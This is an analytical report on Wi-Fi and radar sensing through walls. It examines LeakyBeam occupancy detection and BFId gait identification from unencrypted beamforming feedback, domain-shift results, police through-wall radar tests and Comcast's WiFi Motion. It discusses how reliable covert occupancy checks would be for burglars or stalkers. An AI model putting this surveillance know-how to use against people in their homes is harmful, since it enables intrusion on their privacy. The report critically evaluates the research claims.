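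The paper's abstract gives the rates of 82.7% and 96.7% at 20 m, but the floor plans for the nine layouts appear to put the listener 2 m outside the building. The evidence for 20 m comes from the comparison with CSI, which tested only one model of access point. Balanced accuracy there was 88.3%, close to the 89.7% in the main test, as expected if distance affects only whether messages arrive. About three quarters of the messages still arrived at 20 m through a concrete wall. At 25 m most were lost and accuracy fell sharply. The claim about distance is therefore plausible, but it rests on much less data than the main result.

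The attack worked with ordinary home equipment. Balanced accuracy averaged 91.4% across ten phones, laptops, tablets and smart devices, and was lowest, at 80.8%, for a smart speaker. When the connected device was idle, seven of the eight access points still prompted enough feedback for about 88% accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to follow a person from room to room in a two-storey building with a Wi-Fi device in each of five rooms. This is far weaker evidence than the occupancy test, because they only plotted the most likely room against the true one for a single ten-minute walk and reported no error rate. The listener also had to know where each device was.

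### Rules instead of a trained network

LeakyBeam's detector is a hand-designed sequence of calculations. It cancels random timing errors in the feedback, subtracts the constant part from walls and furniture, and combines what is left across frequencies. It reports movement if the result varies by more than a set amount, and a still person if it finds the steady rhythm of breathing.

The detector combines frequencies using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that some textbooks count as machine learning. But it contains no neural network, and nobody trained it on labelled recordings of occupied and empty homes. Todt and colleagues' table of BFI systems also lists no model architecture for it. The researchers chose the cut-offs by experiment, which could slightly inflate the results if they used some of the same recordings for scoring.

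The improvement over earlier work also came from signal processing. A method that used the feedback without cancelling the timing errors scored 73.9% in the same three places, 16 points below LeakyBeam. Another earlier method reached 88.2%, but it needs feedback in both directions, which only about 1% of devices provide. LeakyBeam achieves its accuracy without deep learning. The attack is possible because devices broadcast detailed information about the room without encrypting it, and conventional methods can interpret it.

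LeakyBeam has no training stage, which also makes the attack more practical, because an outsider can't collect labelled examples inside a stranger's home. The same rules worked in all three places, with balanced accuracies between 88.5% and 91.2% at a distance of 5 m.

### What a verdict of "empty" is worth

A burglar would want to know how often a home is really empty when LeakyBeam calls it empty. This depends on how often the home is empty in the first place, known as the base rate. Suppose it is empty 30% of the time and someone checks it at 1,000 random moments, with LeakyBeam performing as in the main test:

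| True state | LeakyBeam's verdict: "empty" | LeakyBeam's verdict: "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, 300 times | 290 | 10 |
| Occupied, 700 times | 121 | 579 |

There are 411 verdicts of "empty", of which 290 are right. As a formula:

P(empty | verdict "empty") = (0.30 × 0.967) / (0.30 × 0.967 + 0.70 × 0.173) ≈ 0.71

LeakyBeam recognises nearly 97% of empty homes, but it also wrongly calls 17.3% of occupied homes empty. A single verdict of "empty" is therefore right about 71% of the time.

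When LeakyBeam indicates that a home is occupied, it is right about 98% of the time. Its "empty" results are less reliable, and for a home that is empty only 10% of the time, they would be right just 38% of the time. LeakyBeam is therefore more dependable for a stalker checking that someone is in than for a burglar checking that everyone is out.

The occupants' activity also matters, because the 82.7% detection rate assumes that half of them are moving. If everyone at home were sitting still, and LeakyBeam detected 65% of such people, the 71% would fall to about 55%. Checking again a minute later would help less than if the two checks were independent, because a person LeakyBeam missed while they were sitting still is probably still sitting there.

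A burglar who picked a moment at random would find this home empty 30% of the time, so LeakyBeam's 71% is an improvement. But a burglar can also look for lights and parked cars or ring the doorbell. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare LeakyBeam with any of these methods, so we don't know how much it improves on them.

### Recognising people by their walk

Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people from a student panel and recorded them in November 2024. Each person walked back and forth through a Wi-Fi network's signals at a normal pace, and also walked fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Technical faults left usable BFI for 161 people and usable CSI for 170. This was still a large group for the field, since only one of the 24 earlier CSI studies the paper lists tried to tell apart more than 50 people.

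A normal walk produced about 40 feedback messages over roughly four seconds. The researchers trained a network on 80% of the normal walks, about 31 per person, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person in 99.5% of the tests, making about six mistakes in some 1,260 walks. Random guessing among 161 people would be right 0.6% of the time.

The network was a standard recurrent one, which reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The researchers did no signal processing apart from scaling the numbers, because they wanted to see what an attacker without specialist knowledge could achieve. Unlike LeakyBeam's result, BFId's comes from machine learning. The network learned which features of the signal distinguish one person from another, and Todt and colleagues say they still don't know exactly how a person's walk affects the feedback.

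That is some evidence that learning can replace expertise in signal processing. It doesn't measure how much easier the attack has become for a beginner, since security researchers built the system and recorded the data. No one tested an older method on the same BFI, and the nearest comparison used CSI. FreeSense, an early system that matches new recordings to stored ones without a deep network, averaged 69% with six people and did considerably worse with more. LW-WiID, which uses a deep network, scored 100% with 50 people.

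The same simple network reached only 82.4% with CSI. This surprised the researchers, who had expected CSI to do slightly better because BFI is a compressed version of it. But the two kinds of data came from separate access points on separate channels, so the experiment didn't compare CSI with its own compressed version. The BFI summarised a channel 160 MHz wide, while the CSI readings the researchers used covered 53 frequencies, about as many as there are in a 20 MHz channel.

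LW-WiID, which prepares CSI in a way designed for the task, also beat the simple network on the full set of CSI recordings, and Todt and colleagues say that BFId's accuracy with BFI matches LW-WiID's. The gap between 99.5% and 82.4% therefore shows that a simple network learned more easily from BFI in this experiment, not that CSI holds less information about who is walking.

### The person or the visit?

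If the equipment drifts or someone moves a chair between participants, each person's recordings share a background that nobody else's have. A network could then score well on a test like this by learning to recognise the background instead of the person. This would be a form of data leakage, because the same background appears in each person's training and test recordings.

Todt and colleagues checked for this with 45-second recordings of the empty room, made between participants. They gave these recordings to the trained network and counted how often its top two guesses matched the person who had just left or the person about to arrive. The score was 2.34%. Random guesses would score between 1.2% and 2.5%, depending on how one counts a match, so the network found essentially nothing in the recordings that linked them to a particular person.

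This rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which the state of the room alone gives the answer, but not cues that appear only when somebody walks through. Such cues include the effect of shoes or a stiff jacket on the signal while someone is wearing them, and any interaction between a moving body and that day's equipment settings. An empty room is also very different from anything in the training data, so the network's answers there are limited evidence of what it relies on during a walk.

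The results for different walking styles raise the same question. A network trained only on normal walks still identified people reliably from BFI in every other style, with somewhat lower accuracy for fast walking and the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy dropped to between 50 and 60% for the backpack and crate and to around 10% for fast walking and the turnstile. The small effect on BFI accuracy could mean that the method is robust to changes in walking style, but it could also mean that the network relies on something other than how people walk. Likely candidates include height and build, which would be just as useful to a spy, and clothing, which would be much less useful because people change it.

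In an appendix on "alternative data splits", the paper varies only the share of walks used for training, from 80% down to 20%. With 20%, or about eight walks per person, accuracy was still over 90% for BFI but as low as 28% for CSI. BFId can therefore learn to recognize a person from roughly half a minute of walking. The splits don't test recognition on another day, because each one takes its training and test walks from the same recordings.

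Those recordings appear to come from a single visit per person, since participation took up to an hour and the paper describes no return visit. The network was therefore trained and tested on recordings of each person in the same clothes, in the same room and within the same hour. Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question.

In the paper's example of the threat, a government records people who pass a café and uses the phones they are carrying to label the recordings. It later recognises the same people on their way to a protest, when they have left their phones at home. This requires recognising people on different days and in different clothes, and the experiment tested neither. Retesting even thirty of the participants a week later would have been more informative than the empty-room check.

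### A different viewpoint

Todt and colleagues recorded every walk from four viewpoints at once. In BFI, a viewpoint is the path between the access point and the device that sends the feedback. One path ran along the walking route, two crossed it at different heights, and one ended in the neighbouring room. A neural network trained and tested on the same viewpoint did well for all four, with slightly lower accuracy for the neighbouring room.

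Networks trained on one viewpoint mostly failed when the researchers tested them on another. A network trained on the path along the walking route scored below 5% on each of the other three. The best result, a little over 25%, came from the two paths that differed only in height. The researchers had predicted this failure. A body affects the signal differently on each path, so what a network learns about a person on one path doesn't carry over to another.

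In a café, customers' laptops and phones come and go, and each new position creates a new signal path. BFId might therefore work best with devices that never move, such as a television or a fixed camera. A listener can easily collect many viewpoints by recording the feedback from all the devices in range at once, but the neural network still needs labelled examples for each one. The claim that BFId "works from any angle" is accurate only in the sense that the researchers could train a separate neural network for each angle.

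### Choosing from a fixed list

BFId performs closed-set identification. Its final layer divides all the probability among the 161 people in the training data, so it labels a stranger who walks past as one of them. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that this design prevents them from testing how the system handles people it wasn't trained on.

In a public place, the system would have no recordings of most passers-by. Suppose a listener has recordings of 161 people, and on a given day ten of them pass the café along with 990 strangers. Even if a system like BFId identified all ten correctly, it would attach a wrong name to every stranger, and only 1% of its identifications would be right. A practical system would have to reject strangers, and its error rate at that task, which the study doesn't report, would matter far more than its accuracy on the people it has recordings of.

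The participants were also more alike than the general public. Their average age was 23.2 (standard deviation 3.3 years), and the researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Todt and colleagues note that this could affect the result in either direction. Close-fitting clothes expose leg movement, which may make people easier to recognise, but similar clothing removes differences that could otherwise help to identify them. Young adults may also be harder to tell apart than a crowd that includes children and people with walking sticks. All the recordings come from one site. The researchers kept the Wi-Fi network busy to obtain about ten feedback messages a second, although removing many of the messages afterwards reduced accuracy only slightly.

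### The headlines

The study attracted wide coverage in August 2026, ten months after it was presented at a security conference. TechRadar's article, *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission*, reported nearly 100% accuracy across 197 volunteers, regardless of viewing angle or walking style. However, the accuracy figure is for 161 people, and the article omits that the method failed across viewpoints. It does mention that the tests took place in controlled conditions.

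New Atlas, in *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*, was more careful in one important respect, explaining that the model had already trained on recordings of each participant and was choosing among known people. But it also called the method "more reliable identification than a camera", although the researchers didn't test a camera. Neither article mentions that the training and test walks came from a single visit, which is probably the condition that matters most.

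The claim about angles appears in Todt and colleagues' own abstract, which describes very high accuracy "across different walking styles and perspectives". Only the experiments section explains that each perspective had its own training. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, had already reported accuracy of nearly 100% regardless of recording angle. The researchers' university promoted the work in similar terms. Fuchs (2025), in *Unsichtbarer Angriff auf die Privatsphäre*, a summary of a university podcast, describes Wi-Fi as frighteningly easy to use for an attack on privacy. Könemann's (2026) university article, *Even With Your Phone Turned Off, WiFi Can Still Identify You*, still advertised "near-perfect accuracy" at the end of November 2026.

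The coverage is right that people can't protect themselves by switching off their own phones, since the feedback comes from other people's devices, and that a listener doesn't need the network's password. Todt told Dumé that security services and criminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as getting into CCTV cameras or video doorbells. He is concerned because Wi-Fi networks are already almost everywhere and nobody thinks of them as cameras.

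## Do the reported accuracies hold in a new room and with new people?

BFId's 99.5% accuracy came from a test in which the training and test walks were recorded in the same room and probably within the same hour. Many of the field's high scores come from similar conditions. When researchers change the room, the people or the hardware, accuracy usually falls, often from above 90% to below 50%. Engineers call this kind of difference between training and use "domain shift". Training on much larger collections of recordings recovers part of the loss, and one system described in November 2026 lost only about three percentage points in an unfamiliar room. But that system was tested in two laboratories and a corridor, and tests in ordinary homes have produced much worse results.

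### How a model learns the room

Because a person's reflection combines with the fixed paths, the room affects how each movement appears in the signal. At a single frequency, the received power is:

|S + D|² = |S|² + |D|² + 2|S||D| cos θ

- S is the sum of all the fixed paths.
- D is the reflection from the person.
- θ is the difference in phase between the two.

Suppose S has strength 1 and D has strength 0.1, and a step forward changes θ from 90° to 0°. The combined strength rises from about 1.0 to 1.1. In a second room, the fixed paths might add up to a wave of the opposite phase. The same step then changes θ from 270° to 180°, and the combined strength falls from about 1.0 to 0.9. Subtracting the average signal removes |S|² but not the last term, which also depends on the room.

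When a network is trained in one room, each activity produces a consistent pattern, part of which is specific to that room. Training does not penalise the network for relying on that part, because the room never changes.

Speed is a more stable clue because the number of rises and falls per second depends on how fast the path length changes, not on S. Such motion features generalise better, according to Jiang and colleagues, but the measured speed still depends on which way the person moves relative to the equipment. Correcting for that often requires several devices in specific positions, which a covert observer may be unable to arrange.

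### Random splits

Activity datasets usually contain many repetitions by a few people. If researchers shuffle the recordings and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test recording will closely resemble training recordings of the same person doing the same thing in the same room. A network can score well by matching these recordings, so the test can't show whether it would recognise the activity when a stranger performs it. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the training data and inflates the score.

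Varga and Cao (2025), in *Why Partitioning Matters*, measured the effect by rebuilding a published method that recognised seven activities, such as walking, falling and bending. In the dataset, three volunteers each performed every activity 20 times. Varga and Cao first split the recordings at random into training and test sets, as the original researchers had, and then trained on two volunteers and tested on the third.

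| Test | Accuracy | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 92% | 0.92 |
| Rebuilt, random split | 92.9% | 0.928 |
| Rebuilt, people separated | 60.7% | 0.604 |

The F1-score combines two measures. For falls, precision is the share of reported falls that really were falls, and recall is the share of real falls that the model reported. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

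A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1-score of 0.62, closer to the lower of the two. Varga and Cao average the F1-score over all seven activities. They say the random split overestimates it by about 32%, meaning 32 percentage points. The inflated score is 54% higher than the score when the training and test sets contain different people.

This result is better evidence that accuracy drops for a new person than of how much it drops. The lower score comes from 140 recordings of one person, and testing each volunteer in turn would have shown how much the score depends on who is left out. The model was also trained on only two people, so some of the drop may come from a lack of variety in the training data. All the recordings come from one indoor setting, so even the stricter test does not measure accuracy in a new room.

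In *Exposing Data Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, Varga (2024) retested three methods with published scores of 95% or more, using different people for training and testing. Scores fell to 20–25% of the published figures on a dataset of ten people and 16 actions, 39–45% on a dataset of five people, and about two thirds on a dataset of three people. The choice of image filter also mattered less when the people were different, so leakage (testing on people who are also in the training data) can mislead engineers about which method is better as well as how good it is.

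Varga's *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (2024) retrained four more models, and their accuracy fell to between 63 and 72% of the published figures. The retrained models still recognised falls well but often failed to recognise lying down. This paper uses the same three volunteers as the 2025 one, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

Varga and Cao believe that most studies of Wi-Fi activity recognition have tested on people who were also in the training data, though they haven't counted the studies. Such a test is reasonable for a product that a household trains on its own members, but it is weak evidence of how well covert monitoring would work on strangers.

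### Training on 14 datasets

A foundation model is trained on a large, varied body of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Jiang and colleagues built one for Wi-Fi from 14 public datasets, with about 1.3 million CSI samples from four kinds of device. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learned to fill in recordings that had most of their content hidden. This needs no labels, so the training data can include recordings made for different purposes.

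The researchers then trained the network on labelled examples of each task and compared it with an identical network that had not been pretrained. In the hardest tests, neither network had been trained on any data from the test people or environment. The figures below are accuracies without and with pretraining.

| Task | Familiar conditions | New people | New environment | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
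| 55 activities | 76.4% → 77.6% | 18.5% → 31.1% | 6.8% → 19.8% | 1.8% |
| 9 activities, several people present | 47.8% → 42.5% | 39.4% → 45.7% | 37.7% → 47.3% | 11% |
| 9 hand gestures | 91.5% → 91.5% | 54.7% → 67.5% | 33.5% → 41.2% | 11% |
| Identity, 11 walkers | 96.2% → 98.6% | Not applicable | 50.4% → 66.1% | 9% |

Pretraining nearly tripled accuracy on the 55 activities in a new environment, but the network was still wrong four times out of five. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new environments by about a sixth for those activities, an eighth for gestures and a little under a third for identity. Changing the environment lowered accuracy more than changing the people did in nearly every comparison.

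The identity result is the most relevant to surveillance. The network picked the right person out of 11 two thirds of the time in an environment absent from its training data, which is far better than guessing. It kept most of its accuracy when the same people walked along a new track, scoring 94.9%, whereas BFId mostly failed when its viewpoint changed. But this is closed-set identification, and the network needed labelled walks from each of the 11 people in another environment.

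The scores in familiar environments may be slightly too high. Jiang and colleagues cut recordings into two-second clips that overlap by one second. Where a dataset didn't mark separate repetitions, they split it at random, so overlapping clips could end up in both the training and test sets. The results in new environments don't have this problem, but they are somewhat noisy. On the nine activities, the pretrained network scored higher in a new environment than in familiar ones, which is hard to explain except by differences between the tests.

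### More data or larger models

Jiang and colleagues tested on the gesture task whether larger networks or more pretraining data would help. A network with 86 million adjustable parameters beat one with 15 million by only 0.4 percentage points on new people and 0.9 in a new environment. They call model size the bottleneck in one sentence of the introduction, but their results and conclusion indicate that the bottleneck is data.

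More data helped steadily. With a thousandth of the collection, pretraining made the network 5.5 points worse than training from scratch. With a hundredth, the two were about equal, and with all of it, pretraining was well ahead. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew tenfold:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of samples)

The endpoints imply that b, the gain from each tenfold increase in data, is about 6 percentage points for new people and 4 for a new environment. If the trend continued, a hundred times as much data would raise gesture accuracy to about 80% for new people and 49% in a new environment. For a new environment to match the 91.5% accuracy of familiar conditions, the data would have to grow tenfold about 13 times, which is not feasible. More data of the same kind would therefore help with new people much sooner than with new rooms.

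That is a rough projection from one task, and better measurements could change it. The network used only signal strength because some of the datasets had discarded the phase, which contains information about movement and position.

Much of the benefit came from other researchers' recordings. When Jiang and colleagues left the gesture dataset out of pretraining, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 65.8% on new people and 38.6% in a new environment. They take this as evidence that variety matters as well as quantity. The result shows that unrelated recordings help, but separating the effect of variety from that of quantity would require comparing varied and uniform collections of the same size.

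Jiang and colleagues expect that tens or hundreds of times more data would bring large gains, and they name privacy and logistics as obstacles to collecting it. A company with sensors already installed in customers' homes would face fewer logistical problems than a university group.

### Tests in homes

*CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 hours of recordings from 35 people in 26 places, mostly homes, using 16 types of device such as smart speakers and plugs. Users put the devices where they liked, and the recordings include interference from neighbours, appliances and other Wi-Fi traffic. The researchers work for a Wi-Fi sensing company, so they had little reason to make the technique look worse than it is.

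For three tasks, a test used recordings from six people in six homes. None of these recordings were used in training.

| Task | Familiar conditions | New devices | New home | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five activities | 88% | 62% | 55% | 55% |
| Which of six people | 99.6% | 60% | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Which of four distances from the device | 86% | 31% | 30% | 30% |

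Random guessing among four distances would be right 25% of the time, so the network had learned almost nothing about distance that carried over. The activity scores look better but may not be, because the dataset's sample counts suggest that about half of the activity recordings are of walking. If the test data had the same mix, a model that always answered "walking" would score about 50%. The network's F1-score of 47% in the new home is a little more encouraging, since always answering "walking" would give an F1-score of about 33%. Zhu and colleagues also tried six other network designs, and the best reached 59% in the new home.

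These figures depend on one home, one person and two types of device. The paper's error ranges come from training each network three times, so they don't show how much results would vary from home to home.

The 99.6% for identity may also be inflated, because with six people and six homes, a network could identify many of the people by recognising the home, unless several people were recorded in the same home. The 69% that the best design reached on new devices is therefore the better guide.

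Zhu and colleagues report high accuracy on four other tasks: detecting falls, detecting breathing, telling which room someone is in, and telling people from pets, robots and fans. One network identified the correct room 100% of the time. But all these tests used homes that were also in the training data. Even in those homes, accuracy on falls dropped from about 97% in easy conditions to 62–78% when a fan was running, though there were few test samples. Every network stayed above 96% on breathing detection, even with fans running or at greater distances. Breathing detection therefore looks promising for new homes, but the test covered only three people in three homes.

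*SDP* (2026), which proposes a standard way to process and test wireless-sensing data, includes a smaller residential trial. The models were trained on recordings from a living room, then tested in a bedroom and a kitchen, either directly or after light retraining on a few samples. The paper reports consistent trends in the new rooms, but the trial excluded easily confused actions, which makes the task easier than ordinary monitoring.

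### Adapting to a new place

A model can also adapt to a new place after deployment, using unlabelled recordings. This matters for covert use because an observer may be able to collect signals from a home but not labels for them.

*WiTTA-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, compared 20 ways of doing this. It used new recordings of seven people performing seven activities in three rooms, with two makes of Wi-Fi card. The same people took part in every room, so a change of room wasn't also a change of people. The benchmark also used CSLOS, an existing dataset of 30 people and 12 activities. SHOT++, the strongest method overall, makes repeated passes through all the unlabelled recordings from the new place.

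| Test | Same conditions | No adaptation | SHOT++ | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New room, seven activities | 99% | 20–43% | 63–91% | 14% |
| New Wi-Fi card, seven activities | 98–99% | 14–16% | 28–44% | 14% |
| New room, CSLOS | 98–99% | 26–41% | 32–45% | 8% |
| New people, CSLOS | 97–98% | 34–38% | 35–47% | 8% |

Accuracy fell from 99% to between 20 and 43% when the same seven people moved to another room. With a new Wi-Fi card, the model did no better than guessing. According to the benchmark, a new room changes the mix of signal paths, a new person changes the timing and frequency of the movement, and new hardware distorts everything the model has learned to measure.

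SHOT++ recovered much of the lost accuracy in the benchmark's own rooms but very little in CSLOS. Methods that adapt continuously as new data arrives, without going back over it, gained much less in the benchmark's rooms and sometimes reduced accuracy. Someone setting up such a system in a stranger's home would have no labels to check whether adaptation had worked, so they couldn't tell whether the system's accuracy was 91% or 32%.

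The recordings may also have been unusually favourable to adaptation. Methods like SHOT++ encourage the model to spread its answers across the possible activities, and every activity appeared equally often in each of the benchmark's rooms. Activities in a home are much less balanced, since people spend far more time sitting than falling.

### Through a wall

One of the three CSLOS rooms had an 8 cm wooden partition between the transmitter and receiver. Models trained in the other two rooms, an unobstructed laboratory and corridor, scored 38% and 31% there. Models trained in one of those two rooms and tested in the other did no better, scoring 27% and 29%. The partition therefore caused no obvious extra loss of accuracy, and the change of room accounts for most of the drop. This fits RF-Pose's through-wall results, but it is weak evidence about brick or concrete, which block far more of the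 signal than thin wood.

Time may matter as well as place. *On the Generalization of WiFi-Based Person-Centric Sensing in Through-Wall Scenarios* (Strohmayer and Kampel, 2025) tests models across three days. In the released dataset, models train on recordings of walking, sitting and lying from the first day, and are tested on a separate sequence from that day and on recordings from the other two. This design is better than a random split because no test clip has a neighbour in the training data, and because an observer who can't re-enter a building needs a model that still works days later. Strohmayer's thesis on the same line of research, *WiFi-Based Person-Centric Sensing* (2025), still lists poor generalisation across domains among the constraints on practical use.

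Radar systems vary in how well they generalise to new rooms and people. RF-Pose worked in unfamiliar places after training on a large and varied set of recordings. But Gao, Qu and Yang (2024) report in *Generalization Ability Analysis of Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* that existing activity-recognition models for through-wall radar depend heavily on their training data and generalise poorly to different people.

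### Which abilities carry over

Detecting whether anyone is present carries over best to new rooms and people. LeakyBeam did this almost equally well in three places. Movement and breathing change the signal in every room, and detecting presence doesn't require knowing what the change looks like in detail.

Activity recognition carries over only partly to new rooms and people, and less well as the number of activities grows. Estimating distance from the device failed in CSI-Bench, and Wi-Fi systems that estimate body pose have a related weakness, because they place people near the positions in their training data. Identification falls in between, since a network can retain some of what distinguishes a person when the room changes, but only if it already has labelled recordings of that person.

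The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from BeamLens, the BFI-based system in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*. The researchers trained it in two of three environments and tested it in the third, which they also excluded from pretraining.

| Test environment | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 91.3% | 87.8% |
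| Laboratory 2 | 89.5% | 87.3% |
| Corridor | 89.7% | 86.6% |

The average error in joint positions also grew by no more than 0.6 cm. These losses are much smaller than those in WiTTA-Bench, but the systems differ in too many ways to say why. BFI contains less hardware noise than raw CSI, and BeamLens was trained on two environments at a time, while the WiTTA-Bench models were trained on one. The three test environments may also have resembled one another more than two strangers' homes would.

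Other papers from 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *MU-SHOT-Fi* (2026), which covers sensing several people at once, describes a critical gap between laboratory demonstrations and practical use. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (2026) calls unseen users and environments one of the field's central challenges. BeamLens shows that a system can nearly close the gap between a few research spaces. However, someone monitoring a stranger's home would usually face a new room, new people and unfamiliar hardware at once, while most of these tests change only one of them at a time.

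## Who uses through-wall and Wi-Fi sensing outside the laboratory, and under what rules?

Police forces, rescue teams, armies and households already use radio sensing, but their products do much less than the laboratory systems. A handheld police radar detects whether someone is behind a wall and roughly how far away they are. The motion sensing that internet providers offer detects movement near a connected device. Neither shows a person's pose or identity. The home services matter mainly because of their scale. American police had bought about 200 units of the best-known radar by 2015, whereas in August 2026 Comcast, a large US internet provider, began promoting motion sensing on tens of millions of routers. The law is clearest when police scan a home and least clear when private individuals do.

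### Handheld police radar

L-3 CyTerra's Range-R is a half-kilogram radar that an officer holds in one hand. It displays the distance to the strongest reflection and whether the target is moving or still but breathing. The maker's notice in Police Magazine, *RANGE-R* (2015), gives a range of up to 50 feet (15 m) in either case.

The public learned of the device in January 2015, when Heath's *New police radars can 'see' inside homes* reported that at least 50 US agencies had acquired it with little notice to the courts. The maker had sold nearly 200 at about $6,000 each, according to PBS's *Without a warrant, police use radar device to peer inside homes* (2015). The US Marshals Service had spent at least $180,000, enough for about 30. Those figures are more than a decade old, but the radar is still on sale. Extant Aerospace's *Through-Wall Radars* lists a newer version that shows direction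 as well as distance, and another that an operator can run from up to 100 m away.

The original Range-R transmits in a band 240 MHz wide, which gives a range resolution of about 0.6 m. This is fine enough to place a person in a room but far too coarse to separate an arm from the body by distance. RF-Pose, the laboratory radar that drew moving stick figures of people behind walls, had about seven times the bandwidth.

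Hayes and Ericson describe the limits of such radars in a 2014 guide for police, funded by the research arm of the US Department of Justice. Solid metal stops the signal, and metal mesh or reinforcing bars inside a wall can produce erratic readings. The radars may miss someone who is asleep or breathing shallowly, and pets, fans and moving curtains can set them off. Scientific American's *Radar Makes All Houses Glass* reports that the Range-R could not tell a person's breathing from a pet's. The Range-R's manual, reposted as L-3 CyTerra's *L 3 Communications CyTerra 25TWD3000 User Manual*, describes a warning light that comes on when the radar can detect only large body movements.

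### An independent test

Huffman, Hayes and Ericson (2014), in *Through-the-Wall Sensors (TTWS) for Law Enforcement*, tested the Range-R and two radars from another maker, Camero-Tech. These were a pre-production version of the Xaver 100, which cost $9,000, and the Xaver 400, which cost $47,500 and shows several targets on a map. With each device against the wall and one person on the other side, the detection rates were:

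| Barrier | Range-R | Xaver 100 | Xaver 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office cubicle panel | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Wood siding | 80% | 53% | 100% |
| Drywall on metal studs | 80% | 61% | 97% |
| Brick | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| Vinyl siding | 67% | 73% | 93% |
| Glass | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| Cinder block | 58% | 47% | 87% |

These averages combine results for moving and still people, which differed greatly for the Range-R. Through the brick wall, it detected a walking person every time but a standing person only half the time, although the person was never more than 8 m away, about half the advertised range. The Xaver 400 detected 92% of moving targets and 89% of still ones. The samples are small. The Range-R's brick-wall result comes from 30 attempts, apparently 12 with a moving person and 18 with a still one, so its true detection rate for still people could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to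 70%.

A miss matters most to an officer who is about to open a door. Suppose the officer thinks a brick house is as likely to be occupied as empty, and that anyone inside is keeping still. Even if the Range-R never reports a person who isn't there, a reading of "nobody" leaves a substantial chance that someone is:

P(occupied | no detection) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

False alarms would also make a positive reading less trustworthy, but nobody can calculate by how much from this test, because the operators knew that someone was behind the wall and the testers did not try fans or animals. Huffman and colleagues recommend that future tests include fans and animals and use operators who don't know whether the room is occupied. LeakyBeam, the university system that uses Wi-Fi feedback to detect whether anyone is home, therefore has better published evidence on false alarms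 than these commercial radars.

When the testers moved the Xaver 400 back to 12 m from the brick wall, its detection rate fell from 90% to 30%. A fourth device, a prototype called ASTIR, could detect people up to 70 m away in the open. But when a tester walked through an ordinary house, ASTIR never detected him behind more than one barrier. Hayes and Ericson tell police that such radars can work through several walls. ASTIR did work through two thin wooden partitions in a training building, so the number of walls a radar can work through depends heavily on what they contain. The Xaver 400 also did badly in a separate test with no wall, and Huffman and colleagues could not explain why.

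Of the four devices, only ASTIR could save its data for later review. A court must therefore rely on the officer's account of what a Range-R displayed, unless someone recorded the screen.

### Military and rescue radar

Engineers first designed the police radars for military use in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to The Week's *These police radars let officers 'see' inside homes*. Training slides that the US Army cleared for release describe the two-dimensional Range-R as a portable system for detecting "moving and near-stationary targets" through common building materials (CyTerra, 2015). The original Range-R is under US arms export controls, and L-3 CyTerra's *Operator's Manual RANGE-R* warns that nobody may export it without the State Department's authorisation. The published sales count covers only law-enforcement agencies, so it doesn't show how many such radars soldiers use.

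Detecting a still person is harder for rescue teams, because someone under a collapsed building may only be able to breathe. The seller of one rescue radar claims in *The X3Finder Heartbeat and Respiration Detection System* that the radar can detect up to five victims, through as much as 9 m of dense debris or 45 cm of solid concrete. Hayes and Ericson put the limit for the police radars at about 30 cm of poured concrete. But the rescue figures are a seller's maximums, which don't indicate how often the radar misses someone. Much of the information available to buyers also comes from manufacturers. For example, the National Institute of Justice's *Through the Wall Sensors for Law Enforcement*, a 2012 market survey, relied on capabilities that manufacturers reported.

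### Motion sensing from internet providers

Comcast's WiFi Motion detects movement between a customer's router and up to three stationary devices, such as a television or printer. The movement disturbs the signal, and the customer receives a phone notification. Comcast introduced the feature in 2025 and began promoting it much more widely in August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Millions of Comcast WiFi Routers Can Now Tell When You’re Moving Around*. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, puts the number of routers in the tens of millions. The feature is off until a customer turns it on, so the number of homes that use it must be smaller.

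Comcast (2026) states that WiFi Motion records no video and identifies no individuals. The company advertises the wider service as powered by AI but explains motion sensing only as detecting changes in the radio signal, so it is unclear whether machine learning contributes to the sensing. According to Xfinity, Comcast's consumer brand, the app names the device that sensed the movement but does not give the movement's exact location, and it keeps seven days of history.

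Xfinity does not guarantee performance and tells customers that WiFi Motion is not a security service. An optional filter removes small pets from the notifications, but Xfinity warns that the filter can't always tell an animal from a child who weighs 40 pounds (18 kg) or less. All West, which offers a comparable service, mentions false alerts from pets and robotic vacuum cleaners. Its pet option waits for five seconds of movement instead of two before sending an alert, which should reduce false alarms but miss brief movements. Cuckoo's *How to adjust motion sensitivity* lists obstructions and the layout of the home as further problems.

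Comcast's support pages give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for WiFi Motion, so a buyer can't compare it with LeakyBeam or even the Range-R. WiFi Motion runs in far more places than either.

Comcast says it does not monitor the notifications. It also reserves the right to disclose information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice" in connection with a police investigation, a legal dispute involving the company, or a court order or subpoena. Gizmodo found the clause still in place in August 2026. A week of movement records could show when people usually leave home, go to bed or get up at night, even though the system can't identify them.

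### Why products stop at movement

Building materials vary more in the field than in most experiments, and they can change with the weather. Porous concrete blocks absorb moisture from humid air, which Hayes and Ericson say can affect how a radar works. Cinder block was the hardest barrier to sense through in the police test, and Huffman and colleagues suggest moisture as one reason.

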